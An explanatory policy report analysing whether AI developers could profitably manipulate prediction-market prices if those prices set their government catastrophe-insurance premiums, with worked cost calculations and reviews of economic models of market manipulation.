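# Manipulation of prediction markets when premiums or regulation depend on their prices

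## How could a market price decide what an AI developer pays?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as the result of an election or a central bank's next interest rate decision. Traders, journalists and researchers treat the prices as forecasts, and some work on AI policy now considers using such forecasts to set a charge. If a government promises to pay for damage from an AI catastrophe that private insurers will not cover, it may charge the companies it protects a premium, which ought to reflect the risk. A market price is one possible measure of that risk. But a frontier AI developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains the most capable general-purpose models) would then pay less whenever the price fell, and anyone with enough money can move a price. How serious this problem is depends on how the markets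 set prices, what coverage the government sells, and the rule that links the price to the premium.

### Event contracts and their prices

The YES side of an event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, and the NO side pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one side pays, so if YES costs 1 cent, NO costs 99 cents. Buyers on both sides put up their money at the start, and the exchange holds it as collateral until the contract settles.

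Suppose a YES contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, sells for 1 cent. A trader who thinks the chance is 3% expects each contract to pay 3 cents on average, so she buys until the price reaches 3 cents or she runs out of money. A trader who thinks the chance is 0.2% buys NO, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and people read that price as the market-implied probability, so they read 1 cent as 1%.

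Reading the price as a probability assumes that traders care only about the contract's payout, that informed people are able and willing to trade, and that trading costs are small relative to the price. The last assumption is weakest when the price is near zero. A trader who buys NO at 99 cents and holds it for a year earns at most 1 cent, and the same 99 cents might well earn more in a savings account. For a tail contract, which covers a very unlikely and very costly event, fees and lost interest can exceed the price.

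Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices and quantities that people currently offer. If the book holds 10,000 YES contracts for sale at 1 cent and another 10,000 at 2 cents, someone who buys 15,000 spends $200, and the next buyer pays 2 cents per contract.

An automated market maker does away with the list. It is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula as people trade. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Once the program has sold *y* YES contracts and *n* NO contracts, it quotes a YES price of

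price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where *b* is a number that the operator picks. With *b* at 10,000, a trader who buys about 7,000 YES contracts for roughly $100 moves the quote from 1 cent to 2 cents. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move, and exposes the operator to larger losses. What *b* controls is market depth: how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. In an order book nobody controls it. Depth there comes from whoever happens to have offers standing, and they can withdraw them.

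### What the government would be selling

Governments give indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses, where the possible loss is too large for private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, estimates that private insurers provide almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion. It suggests that for AI, private insurance should pay first and the government should cover the excess. In return, the government could require security measures, transparency or contributions to the cost.

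Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government carries the risk even if it charges nothing and has signed nothing, because it cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. Cristian Trout, who is also the lead contributor to the 2026 report, has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with a commercial interest in AI insurance. His account of the older programmes mostly matches official documents.

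His main example is nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers could provide only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal money and capped the industry's liability at the total, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2021 report to Congress. Operators paid a yearly fee for the federal layer of $30 per 1,000 kilowatts of the reactor's thermal capacity. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts would therefore have paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of protection. That fee would match the government's average cost only if the chance of a full payout were about 1 in 5,600 a year, but the formula did not take the chance of an accident into account.

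The schedule is still in force. Under NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, the rate steps down from $30 to $6 as the federal share of the cover shrinks. Apart from some small minimum fees, the charge for an ordinary reactor depends only on the size of the cover and the licensed capacity, so a careful operator pays the same as a careless one with an identical reactor. Trout concludes that the fee can have influenced only the choice of maximum power output when the plant was being designed.

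Large reactors no longer need the federal layer of coverage. In 1975 Congress began requiring their owners to promise contributions after an accident at any one of them. By November 1982, $5 million from each of eighty reactors and $160 million of ordinary insurance covered the full $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the money now available per incident at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress has committed to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary, which the NRC distinguishes from a guarantee.

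A flat fee for government cover gives a firm no added reason to take care, though other pressures, such as reputation, still apply. Suppose a firm has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss that the government has agreed to cover, and $10 million of extra safety work would halve that chance. The work would save the government an average of $50 million a year. Under a flat fee, the firm would pay the whole $10 million and save nothing on its cover. Under a risk-priced premium, which rises and falls with the estimated probability and size of the loss, the firm's bill would fall by $50 million, five times the cost of the work.

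A crude fee can still be useful. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that a charge tied to scale discourages a company from doing too much of a risky thing, even if it does not reward doing it more safely. But federal schemes have a mixed record. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the US terrorism programme also charges essentially flat rates, and collects them only after an attack. He cites evidence that the programme led insurers to behave less carefully than their counterparts under similar schemes abroad. The federal flood programme tries to price risk, but has struggled to do so and to finance itself.

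### Where would the probability come from?

Setting a risk-priced premium requires a probability, and there is no record of past losses from AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, calls this lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI risks. An agency could make its own estimate, but official estimates of rare disasters can be badly wrong. Trout reports that in the 1970s nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor years, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the latest government study. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. This is only one case, but it is encouraging for the use of forecasts from people with money at risk. Those insurers had to pay out if their estimate was too low, and they had no larger interest elsewhere that a low estimate would have served.

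In 2024, Trout proposed using a survey of experts to help set what developers pay. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be mandatory for any developer training a model above a set level of "effective compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each such run, based on its effective compute. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. Experts inside and outside government would estimate how likely they are, by answering questions such as how probable disaster D is within time t for a model trained on compute x. The survey would run at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and the scale of fees would stay fixed in between. A developer that had skipped the last survey could not start training a new frontier model. Experts would receive payments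 designed to reward truthful answers, instead of trading profits.

Trout wants the developers themselves among the experts, because they know things that outsiders do not. He acknowledges that a developer that pays the fee has an incentive to understate the risk, and can expect its competitors to do the same. To counter this, he suggests that the agency could pay very large rewards for honesty, or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. He also proposes that independent experts heavily outnumber the companies, and that anyone caught colluding face large fines.

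This scheme does not use a prediction market. The paper calls it "market-based" only because private parties would compete to supply good risk estimates and good safety research, which the fees would help to fund. Trout's July 2025 revision does not mention prediction markets, but his later research agenda does. The agenda, set out for applicants to an AI safety research fellowship on the MATS page *Cristian Trout*, concerns a federal backstop for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. It describes forecasting those losses well enough to charge risk-priced premiums as the critical challenge, and suggests that the answer "probably looks like modifying existing forecasting methods like prediction markets and peer prediction mechanisms". The 2024 survey is a peer prediction method. Trout has not published a design for a modified prediction market.

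Companies would be equally tempted to understate the risk in a survey or a market, but the defences that Trout proposes would not carry over unchanged from a survey to a market. An agency that runs a survey chooses who answers and can exclude one company's answers from the calculation. On an open exchange, a company can trade through a subsidiary or a friendly fund, and each trade changes the price that the next trader sees.

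### From a price to a premium

The most direct rule uses the price as the premium rate. If YES trades at 1 cent, the developer pays 1% of the covered loss. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a forum post, argues for something close to this, a floating price on risk, with insurers who disagree betting against each other until they converge. The rule is simple and fast because new evidence moves the price, and the charge follows without a hearing or a committee. However, any distortion in the price also distorts the charge.

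A government could instead treat the price as one input among several. Trout and colleagues already recommend that insurers use AI systems' scores on safety and performance tests in their pricing, and a market price could be used alongside such evidence. If an expert survey gave 1.2%, a catastrophe model gave 0.8% and the market price was 1 cent, or 1%, the equally weighted average would be 1%. If someone then drove the market price down to half a cent, the average would fall only to about 0.83%.

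The price could also trigger a review instead of setting the premium directly. For example, the regulator might have to inspect the developer's safeguards or reconsider its premium if YES stays above 2 cents for a month. The developer would then care little about a move from 0.5 to 1 cent but a great deal about a move from 1.9 to 2.1 cents.

None of the three US programmes described above uses an event-contract price in any of these roles. The nuclear fee follows the capacity schedule, the terrorism charge applies after an attack at essentially flat rates, and the flood programme calculates its own rates. Other agencies may consult such prices, but for AI cover the idea is still only part of a research agenda.

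### The running example

The direct rule is the easiest to analyse, and it exposes the premium most fully to the market, so the running example adopts it. A government covers a developer for an AI catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. If the catastrophe happens within the year, the government pays the full amount; if not, it pays nothing. An event contract exists on exactly that event over exactly that year. The developer's annual premium is

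premium = price of YES (in dollars) × $100 billion.

The true risk is 1% a year. The fair premium, meaning one equal to the government's average yearly payout, is therefore $1 billion.

The loss figure has some basis. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, which they think could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a wider slowdown. That direct damage is about six times what the nuclear industry's arrangements can pay for one accident, and about half the NRC's figure for the damage from Fukushima. The 1% risk is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not anyone's estimate. In practice no one would know the true risk, but the example assumes a value so that errors in the price can be measured.

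The calculation also assumes that a single developer pays the whole premium, though in reality several might share it. The charge is yearly, whereas Trout's would apply to each training run. The fair premium also leaves out the trillions in wider damage and the margin that a private insurer would add for holding capital against so large a loss.

In this example, the developer saves $100 million a year for every tenth of a cent the price falls. If YES traded at half a cent instead of one cent, the developer would pay $500 million instead of $1 billion, even though the danger was the same. This saving is the developer's outside stake, meaning what it gains outside the market when the price moves. A trader who trades for such a gain, rather than because the contract is mispriced, is a manipulator.

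## When would pushing the price down pay for itself?

The developer profits from pushing the price of YES from 1 cent to half a cent if the trades cost it less than the $500 million it saves on its premium. That cost depends mainly on whether anyone buys YES at the lower price, and on what the developer gives up by locking money away as collateral.

The figures below are this report's own calculations for the running example, not published estimates. They assume that the developer knows the true risk is 1%, could earn 4% a year on its money elsewhere, and is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average gain or loss).

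### If nobody trades back

Suppose the contract trades against an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic rule with *b* at $10 million, and no other trader reacts. The developer lowers the YES price by buying NO from the program. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a trader who moves the probabilities receives *b* × ln(new probability / old probability) for whichever outcome occurs, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the catastrophe happens, its probability has gone from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer loses

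$10 million × ln(0.01 / 0.005) ≈ $6.9 million.

If the catastrophe happens, the developer loses the $6.9 million it put in. If it doesn't, the developer gains about $50,000, because its trade raised the market's probability of no catastrophe from 99% to 99.5%. Weighted by the true chances of the two outcomes, its average loss is about $19,000. The developer also gives up a year's interest on the $6.9 million, which at 4% is about $280,000. So it spends roughly $300,000 to save $500 million.

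Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the average trading loss for a push of any size. If *p* is the probability the trader believes and *q* is where she leaves the price, she loses

*b* × [ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ].

The loss is tiny when *q* is close to *p*. Pushing the price from 1 cent to 0.9 cents would cost the developer about $540 on average, plus about $42,000 in interest, and would save it $100 million.

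The developer also has no reason to stop at half a cent. If nobody trades against it, its best choice is to push the price to about 0.0005 cents, provided the program will quote a price that low. It would lock up $76 million, lose less than $4 million on average including interest, and avoid almost all of the $1 billion premium. In practice, such a low price would attract attention, which may be a better reason for restraint than the cost.

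A deeper market would raise the cost of the push in proportion to *b*. To make the half-cent push unprofitable, the operator would need a *b* of about $17 billion and could lose up to $78 billion if the catastrophe happened. The operator would then be carrying most of the risk that the government set out to cover.

### If counter-traders buy

The $300,000 figure assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, warns against judging manipulation that way, because a distorted price attracts informed traders who can profit from it. For example, a counter-trader might buy YES at half a cent because she thinks it is worth 1 cent. If enough counter-traders arrive, the developer can hold the price down only by selling them as many contracts as they want.

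In real markets, other traders seem to reverse a price push only partly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*) pushed prices at random in a field experiment and found that other traders undid part of the change, but some of it was still visible 60 days later.

Each contract that the developer sells brings in half a cent and costs it 1 cent on average, so it loses half a cent. It breaks even when those losses use up the $500 million saving:

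$500 million / $0.005 = 100 billion contracts.

Since each contract pays $1, the payout on 100 billion contracts is $100 billion, the same as the covered loss. If the developer pushes the price from *p* to *q*, it saves (*p* − *q*) on every dollar of cover and loses (*p* − *q*) on every contract it sells. The saving and the loss are equal when the open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, equals the number of dollars covered, however far the price has moved. A developer that has sold that many contracts has in effect given up its insurance, because after a catastrophe the government would pay out $100 billion and the developer would owe the same amount to the counter-traders.

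No developer could easily do this, because it would need the money in advance. A seller of YES has to set aside the full $1 payout, of which the buyer provides half a cent and the seller 99.5 cents. A year's interest on the seller's share at 4% is about 4 cents, which raises the cost per contract from 0.5 cents to about 4.5 cents and lowers the break-even to about 11 billion contracts. Counter-traders could buy all of them for about $56 million.

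| Yearly return the developer gives up on its collateral | Cost per contract sold | Break-even open interest | What counter-traders pay | What the developer locks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 cents | 100 billion | $500 million | $99.5 billion |
| 0.5% | 1.0 cents | 50 billion | $250 million | $50 billion |
| 4% | 4.5 cents | 11 billion | $56 million | $11 billion |
| 10% | 10.5 cents | 4.8 billion | $24 million | $4.8 billion |

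The 10% row may better fit a fast-growing company with better uses for its cash. A developer may also run out of cash well before it reaches break-even. With $1 billion to spend, it could sell about 1 billion contracts, and counter-traders could buy them all for $5 million.

Choosing a different target price does not help the developer much. Pushing the price lower raises the break-even number of contracts but makes each one cheaper to buy. At 4% interest, counter-traders need the most money, about $56 million, when the developer pushes the price to roughly half a cent. They need only about $18 million when it pushes the price to a tenth of a cent. It is unclear whether informed people would stake even that much on an AI catastrophe.

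The $56 million figure also depends on the developer holding its position all year. If the government read the price on a single day, the developer could sell for a week, let the government set the premium, and then buy the contracts back at 1 cent. It would still lose half a cent per contract, but less than a tenth of a cent in interest. The break-even would return to about 87 billion contracts, and counter-traders would need about $430 million to reach it.

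### If the exchange pays interest on collateral

Some exchanges pay traders interest on the money they lock up. Kalshi, a large US prediction market, advertises a variable 3.5% a year on cash and on open positions, including the collateral behind them, down from 4.05% when it introduced the scheme. The futures exchange CME Group pays a quarter of a percentage point less on cash collateral at its clearing house than the Federal Reserve pays banks on their reserves, according to its *Cash Interest Rates and Non-Cash Collateral Fees*.

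Interest of this kind removes most of the developer's cost. If the exchange pays 3.5% when the market rate is 4%, the developer gives up only half a percentage point, and the break-even rises from 11 billion contracts to 50 billion. At 4.05%, the developer gives up no interest, and only the trading loss remains. Exchanges pay interest to encourage traders to hold positions for a long time, and honest sellers of an overpriced tail contract need it, but it also makes holding a price down cheaper.

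Lower collateral would have a similar effect. In September 2026, Kalshi's clearing house asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, for permission to offer margin on event contracts, according to The New Republic's *Kalshi Begs Trump Administration for Even More Power*. Margin lets a trader put up only part of the possible loss. Kalshi said it would apply to contracts that expire far in the future, which would suit a yearly catastrophe contract. In October, The Paypers' *Kalshi taps BitGo for crypto margin collateral* still described the request as an application.

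If the developer had to post only a tenth of the usual sum to sell contracts and paid nothing for the leverage, the interest cost would drop from 4 cents to 0.4 cents a contract. But the clearing house would depend on the developer to pay the other nine-tenths after a catastrophe, so it would have good reason to refuse or to charge heavily.

### If the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway

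So far a dollar lost in a catastrophe has counted the same as any other dollar, but a developer that the catastrophe would destroy has no reason to count such losses. Trout describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", in which a disaster is so large that hardly anyone responsible could pay for it. Even with government cover, the company might not survive, because victims could sue for damage above the covered $100 billion or regulators could shut it down.

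If such a developer sells YES and no catastrophe happens, it keeps the half cent. If a catastrophe does happen, it loses collateral that its creditors would have taken anyway. So although selling YES loses half a cent per contract on average, the developer gains half a cent in the only outcome that matters to it.

If the exchange pays the full market rate on collateral, this developer profits on every contract it sells, even with no premium at stake. Counter-traders cannot make the strategy unprofitable by buying more, and only the developer's cash limits its sales. If the exchange pays no interest, the developer gives up about 4 cents of interest per contract to earn half a cent, so it would lose money without the $500 million saving. With the saving, it breaks even at about 14 billion contracts, compared with 11 billion for a company that expects to survive.

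An interest rate of 3.5% falls in between. Even without any premium, selling at half a cent roughly breaks even, and selling at 1 cent, the accurate price, earns about half a cent. A developer in this position would therefore push an accurate price down whether or not the government used it.

The counter-traders would still get their money, because the exchange holds the collateral. The developer's lenders would lose, along with any victims whose claims exceed the government cover. Lenders could anticipate this and forbid the trade in their loan agreements, but a company funded mostly by shareholders has fewer lenders to object.

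### One price for the industry or one for each firm

Suppose five equal developers share the $100 billion cover and the premium, and a single industry-wide contract sets the price. Halving the price still saves $500 million, but each developer gets only $100 million of it, whether or not it traded. Each would therefore prefer the others to pay for pushing the price down. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that groups of manipulators in earlier laboratory experiments faced this same free-rider problem, which may have weakened their attempts.

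How much free-riding protects the price depends on whether anyone trades against the push. If nobody does, the push costs $300,000, and any one of the five developers would pay for it alone. If others do trade against it, a lone developer that gives up 4% on its collateral breaks even at only 2.2 billion contracts, which would cost the counter-traders about $11 million instead of $56 million. An agreement among the five would remove this protection, as would an investor with large shareholdings in all of them.

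The drawback of an industry-wide price is that each developer gains little from reducing its own risk. Say each developer contributes 0.2 percentage points of the 1% risk. A developer that halved its own risk would lower the total to 0.9% and the shared premium by $100 million, but would save only $20 million itself. If each developer had a separate contract on a catastrophe caused by its own systems, the same improvement would save it the full $100 million.

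A firm-specific contract also ends the free-riding, because a developer that pushes down its own price keeps the whole saving. But it gives rivals a reason to push the price up. Trout noticed this incentive in his survey scheme and considered it an advantage. If a developer's answers cannot lower its own fee, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them would pay less if they agreed to understate the risk, but each gains by raising its competitors' fees.

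In a market, a rival needs much less money to push the price up than the developer needs to push it down. Suppose a contract on one developer has an accurate price of 0.2 cents, in the same program with *b* at $10 million. A rival that buys YES until the price reaches 0.4 cents puts in about $20,000, loses about $6,000 of that on average, and adds $200 million to the developer's premium. The developer would have to lock up $6.9 million to push the price back down.

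Independent traders would not help much to push the price down, because selling YES at 0.4 cents ties up 99.6 cents for a year to earn an average of 0.2 cents. Without interest on collateral, it therefore costs much more to hold a tail contract's price down than to hold it up, so firm-specific premiums might well err on the high side.

The format of the contracts can also affect how much money an investor must lock up. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* describes an optional feature that gives traders cash back early when they hold hedged positions in a group of mutually exclusive markets. If an exchange asked which of the five developers would cause the first catastrophe, at most one contract could pay, so under a rule like this an investor who sold YES on all five might have to lock up enough for one payout instead of five.

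Developers can also change how likely a catastrophe is. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* distinguishes manipulating a price from manipulating the outcome the market predicts. A developer that has sold YES on its own catastrophe loses money if the catastrophe happens, which gives it one more reason to be careful, unless it would go bankrupt anyway. A rival holding YES on that developer would profit from its disaster. The sums involved in a cheap push are probably too small to tempt anyone into sabotage, but they would still give the rival a reason to want the disaster.

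Others besides rivals might want a higher price. Chen and colleagues give the example of a health agency that decides how much flu vaccine to buy from a market forecast of flu activity, so vaccine makers gain by pushing the forecast up. Companies that sell safety testing or security to AI developers would similarly gain from a higher price, as would research groups if the fees funded safety research, as Trout proposes.

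The government also has a mild interest in a high price. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear indemnity scheme has earned it modest net revenue. An agency is unlikely to trade on its own market, but it might be slow to question a price that was too high. These interests would offset the developers' interest in a low price only by luck, since nothing makes the two sides equally rich or equally willing to trade.

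### How published models describe the outside stake

Under the premium rule, the developer's saving grows in proportion to the fall in the price. The model in Chen and colleagues can include this case. A trader in the model receives her market winnings plus an outside payoff, which can be any function of the final price that never falls as that price rises. The vaccine maker gains from a higher price, so the model fits the developer once the direction is reversed.

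Their test for when honest trading breaks down compares the trading loss with the outside gain, as above. They calculate the gain by assuming that the next trader treats the false price as accurate, and they leave out interest. For the half-cent push, the loss is $19,000 and the gain is $500 million.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, instead assume a quadratic preference, in which the manipulator has a target price and its loss grows with the square of the price's distance from that target. Someone trying to make a candidate look competitive might behave like that, since getting close to the target is nearly as good as hitting it. A developer that pays a fixed amount for each cent of the price has no target above zero, and every tenth of a cent it takes off the price saves it the same amount.

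Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014) considers the extreme case of a manipulator who does not care about market losses. Their example is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, who would willingly overpay to raise the market's forecast of how often others will cite a paper. Similarly, the manipulators in a laboratory experiment by Deck and colleagues earned money only when people watching the market made bad forecasts, and their trading results did not affect their pay.

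Neither assumption quite fits a developer. A developer that expects to survive a catastrophe counts all its losses, so lost interest and counter-traders can deter it from pushing the price down. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it ignores its losses in that case, but still counts the interest it loses in every other year.

Deck and colleagues also describe a case close to the premium rule. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices quickly indicated which company was responsible, months before the official investigation finished. Deck and colleagues argue that if the law had assigned liability based on those price movements, the companies involved would have had an enormous incentive to manipulate their own shares.

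*Manipulation in Prediction Markets (2026)* simulates a large trader with a biased view who trades among people who partly follow the price. The simulation can show how a distortion spreads, but not whether pushing the price was worth the cost, because the large trader has no premium to save.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets (2026)* studies a trader who buys an event contract on an asset's price and then trades the asset to make the contract pay out. She has to buy her outside stake, the contract, and an ordinary trader who bought the same contract bears the loss. A developer would get its stake free with its insurance, and the government would bear the loss.

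## What does theory say about traders who correct a manipulator?

Other traders can make it expensive to push a price, but they will buy only if they expect to profit. Hanson and Oprea argue that a manipulator creates that profit and can therefore make a market more accurate. The argument first appeared in Hanson and Oprea (2004), *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*. The title of the 2009 version claims only that a manipulator *can* aid accuracy. The weaker wording is right because the result rests on assumptions that a contract on an AI catastrophe may not meet.

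### The Hanson-Oprea model

The model adapts one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. A trader with private information, some traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker meet in a single round of trading. The market maker is a dealer who takes the other side of every order. It sees only the total and cannot tell who ordered what. Competition from other dealers forces it to set the price at its best estimate of the contract's value:

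price = estimate before trading + λ × (net purchases − net purchases expected),

where λ is the amount by which one extra contract moves the price. The deeper the market, the smaller λ is.

Economists call people who trade for unrelated reasons noise traders, and the informed trader needs them to make a profit. Suppose she knows that a contract is worth 60 cents and the market maker's estimate is 50. She buys, and the market maker raises the price only part of the way to 60, because the orders might have come from noise traders. She earns the difference between the price she pays and 60 cents, and on average the noise traders pay for it.

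Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator that weighs its trading profit against the quadratic preference described earlier:

payoff = trading profit − *k* × (price − target)².

The number *k* measures how badly the manipulator wants to hit the target. Everyone knows *k*, the average target and how widely the target might vary, but only the manipulator knows the target itself.

The average target has no effect on the price because the market maker allows for it. If everyone expects the manipulator to sell a million contracts, and a million sales arrive, the market maker has learned nothing and leaves the price alone. The manipulator cannot escape by staying at home either. The market maker would see a million fewer sales than it expected, read the difference as buying, and raise the price. In a simplified version where the manipulator has no information about the event, the part of its order that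 moves the price is

actual order − expected order = *k* × (target − average target) / (1 + *k*λ).

A manipulator whose target matches what other traders expected does not move the price, however extreme the target is, but one whose target is lower than expected pushes it down. Across many markets, the effects of unexpectedly low and unexpectedly high targets cancel out.

Uncertainty about the manipulator's target makes the orders hard to predict, so they work like extra noise trading. In Kyle's model, more noise has no direct effect on accuracy, because the market maker reacts less to each order and the informed trader places larger ones, so the price reflects as much of her information as before. But her profit rises, so more people find it worthwhile to do research and trade on it.

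A made-up case gives a sense of the size of this effect. A contract trades at around 50 cents, its true value typically differs from that by 10 cents (one standard deviation), and finding out the true value costs $100,000. Kyle's formulas, extended to several informed traders, give these results:

| Typical size of the noise orders (one standard deviation) | Traders who pay for research | Profit of each before research costs | Share of the uncertainty that the price removes |
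|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million contracts | None (one would earn only $75,000) | None | None |
| 3 million | 1 | $150,000 | 1/2 |
| 6 million | 2 | $141,000 | 2/3 |
| 9 million | 3 | $130,000 | 3/4 |

If an unpredictable manipulator raises the noise from 3 million contracts to 6 million, a second trader does the research and the price becomes more accurate. The manipulator pays for this through its trading losses.

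The mechanism is weaker when the price is near zero. By the same formulas, it takes at least 2 million contracts of noise to attract one researcher to the 50-cent contract. If the contract trades at 1 cent and its true value typically differs from that by half a cent, the minimum is 40 million, because each contract offers a twentieth of the profit.

Even in theory, noise does not always make prices more informative. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* models a manipulator whose trades make the closing price of the underlying asset less informative. In an older model by Kumar and Seppi, manipulation did not change how informative the price was.

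### A developer whose motive everyone knows

The premium rule makes it public that the developer in the running example wants a lower price. Other traders therefore don't have to guess its target, but they do have to estimate how many contracts it will sell.

The market maker in Kyle's model can work out how many contracts the developer will sell. Selling one more contract lowers the price by λ, which saves the developer λ × $100 billion in premium but also reduces what it receives for every contract it sells. These effects balance at 100 billion contracts, one for each dollar of cover, which is also the break-even quantity from the earlier calculation without interest. A market maker that expects exactly this sale leaves the price at 1 cent, so the developer still owes the full $1 billion premium.

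So in this model a known motive does not stop the market from working, and may even be easier to deal with than a hidden one. But the calculation ignores budgets, and no developer could put up the collateral for so large a sale. Other traders would have to guess how much cash the developer had to spare, what that cash could earn elsewhere and whether the company expected to survive a catastrophe. In the model, a wrong guess moves the price, and the prospect of such errors attracts researchers.

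In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson claims only that the theory and evidence create "a reasonable presumption" that manipulators with a lot of money would not be a disaster. A commenter quoted the paper's list of assumptions, which includes risk-neutral traders, normally distributed values, no transaction costs, no budget limits and a single manipulator. The commenter singled out the assumptions that budgets are unlimited and that everyone knows how strong the desire to manipulate is, and argued that a convincing case would use rough real-world figures for both. Another commenter replied that economists do not expect a model to be exactly realistic.

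For an AI catastrophe contract, the commenter is right about budgets but probably wrong about motive. Everyone could infer from the size of the insurance cover how much the developer wants a low price. But a probability of 1% cannot follow a normal distribution with much spread, because it cannot fall below zero. Traders also pay fees and lose interest on the money they stake, and few of them are indifferent to risk.

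Another assumption is that traders choose an "interior" quantity of information, meaning that they do some research and could do slightly more or less. In the first row of the table nobody does any, and a small increase in noise changes nothing. Orders do not move the price in Kyle's model in that case, because the market maker knows that nobody is informed and ignores them. An automated market maker that follows the logarithmic rule would still move the price. Huang and Shoham point out that the Hanson-Oprea result does not apply to such programs.

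### When the market cannot tell news from manipulation

Developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, so some of their trades would contain real information. A second commenter on Overcoming Bias asked how an insider with better information could move a price from 65% to 64% if other traders can stop a manipulator from moving it to 66%.

Huang and Shoham study this with one manipulator, which trades first, and one honest trader, who trades second and has information of her own. They find three outcomes, depending on what the honest trader believes:

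- If she knows that the first trader is a manipulator, she ignores its trade. The manipulator can then affect the final price only by trading last.
- If she has no idea that manipulators exist, the manipulator imitates someone with the most extreme information possible, and she believes it.
- If she is unsure, the manipulator varies its behaviour, imitating one or another of the more extreme signals. Always choosing the most extreme can backfire, because if honest people rarely have such strong information, the trade gives the manipulator away.

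The uncertain case seems closest to an open exchange, where a developer can trade through a subsidiary. Suppose the catastrophe risk averages 1%, but one time in five there is good news and the risk is only 0.5%. Otherwise it is 1.125%. Other traders see someone push the price down to half a cent. They think this trader is equally likely to be a manipulator with no information, who would always make this trade, or an honest insider, who would make it only after good news. The chance that the trade came from the insider is then 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or one in six, so the others buy until the price is back up to 0.92 cents.

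The manipulator saves $83 million, far less than the $500 million it hoped for. When nobody makes the trade, the price rises to 1.125 cents, and across all cases it still averages 1 cent. But the price no longer reflects most of the news. After good news, the correct premium is $500 million, but the developer pays about $917 million. Huang and Shoham make a related criticism of Hanson and Oprea, finding it unsurprising that traders who know the manipulator's average target can cancel its effect on the average price. But a developer's bill depends on the price in its own market in a particular year.

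Chen and colleagues, whose flu vaccine example appeared above, are more optimistic about the case where everyone knows the motive. They show that the market can often still recover all the information in a separating equilibrium, where traders with different information behave differently, so others can tell them apart. A developer with good news has to make a trade so costly that a developer with bad news would not copy it.

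In the running example, that trade would require about $18 billion in collateral. Suppose the true risk is either 0.5% or 1.5%, and only the developer knows which. A dangerous developer would save $1 billion by passing as safe. If it gives up 4% interest on its collateral and has a 1.5% chance of losing the collateral, copying the safe developer's trade stops being profitable at about $18 billion. A safe developer would have to lock up that much, at an average cost of about $820 million, to prove that it deserved the $1 billion saving. If it couldn't, the two types would trade alike and the price would not reflect what the developer knew.

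Even this costly trade can prove that a developer is safe only if the developer would stay solvent after a catastrophe. The trade distinguishes safe developers from dangerous ones only because a dangerous developer expects to lose its collateral more often. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe ignores that loss, so the trade costs both types the same and other traders learn nothing from it.

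### When the price changes the decision

In the models so far, the price affects what someone pays but not the event. In many proposed uses, the price could also affect the event, because a government that watches the price may act on it.

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes how a speculator with no information and no outside stake can profit when managers react to their company's share price. The speculator sells the company's shares short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. The price falls, and the managers suspect that informed investors know something bad and cancel a good project. The company is now worth less, so the speculator can buy the shares back at a lower price. The reverse strategy fails because, if the speculator buys shares, the managers may invest too much, which lowers the value of the shares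 the speculator now holds.

This trick depends on a decision that makes the false price come true. A regulator that responds to danger instead moves the actual risk away from the false price. If someone buys YES to make an AI developer look dangerous and the regulator tightens the safeguards, a catastrophe becomes less likely and the buyer's contracts lose value. If the developer sells YES and the regulator relaxes the safeguards, the risk rises and the developer's position loses value. The trick would work if a high price increased the danger, for example because a small developer paid its higher premium out of its safety budget. A speculator could then buy YES, wait for the budget cut and sell at a profit.

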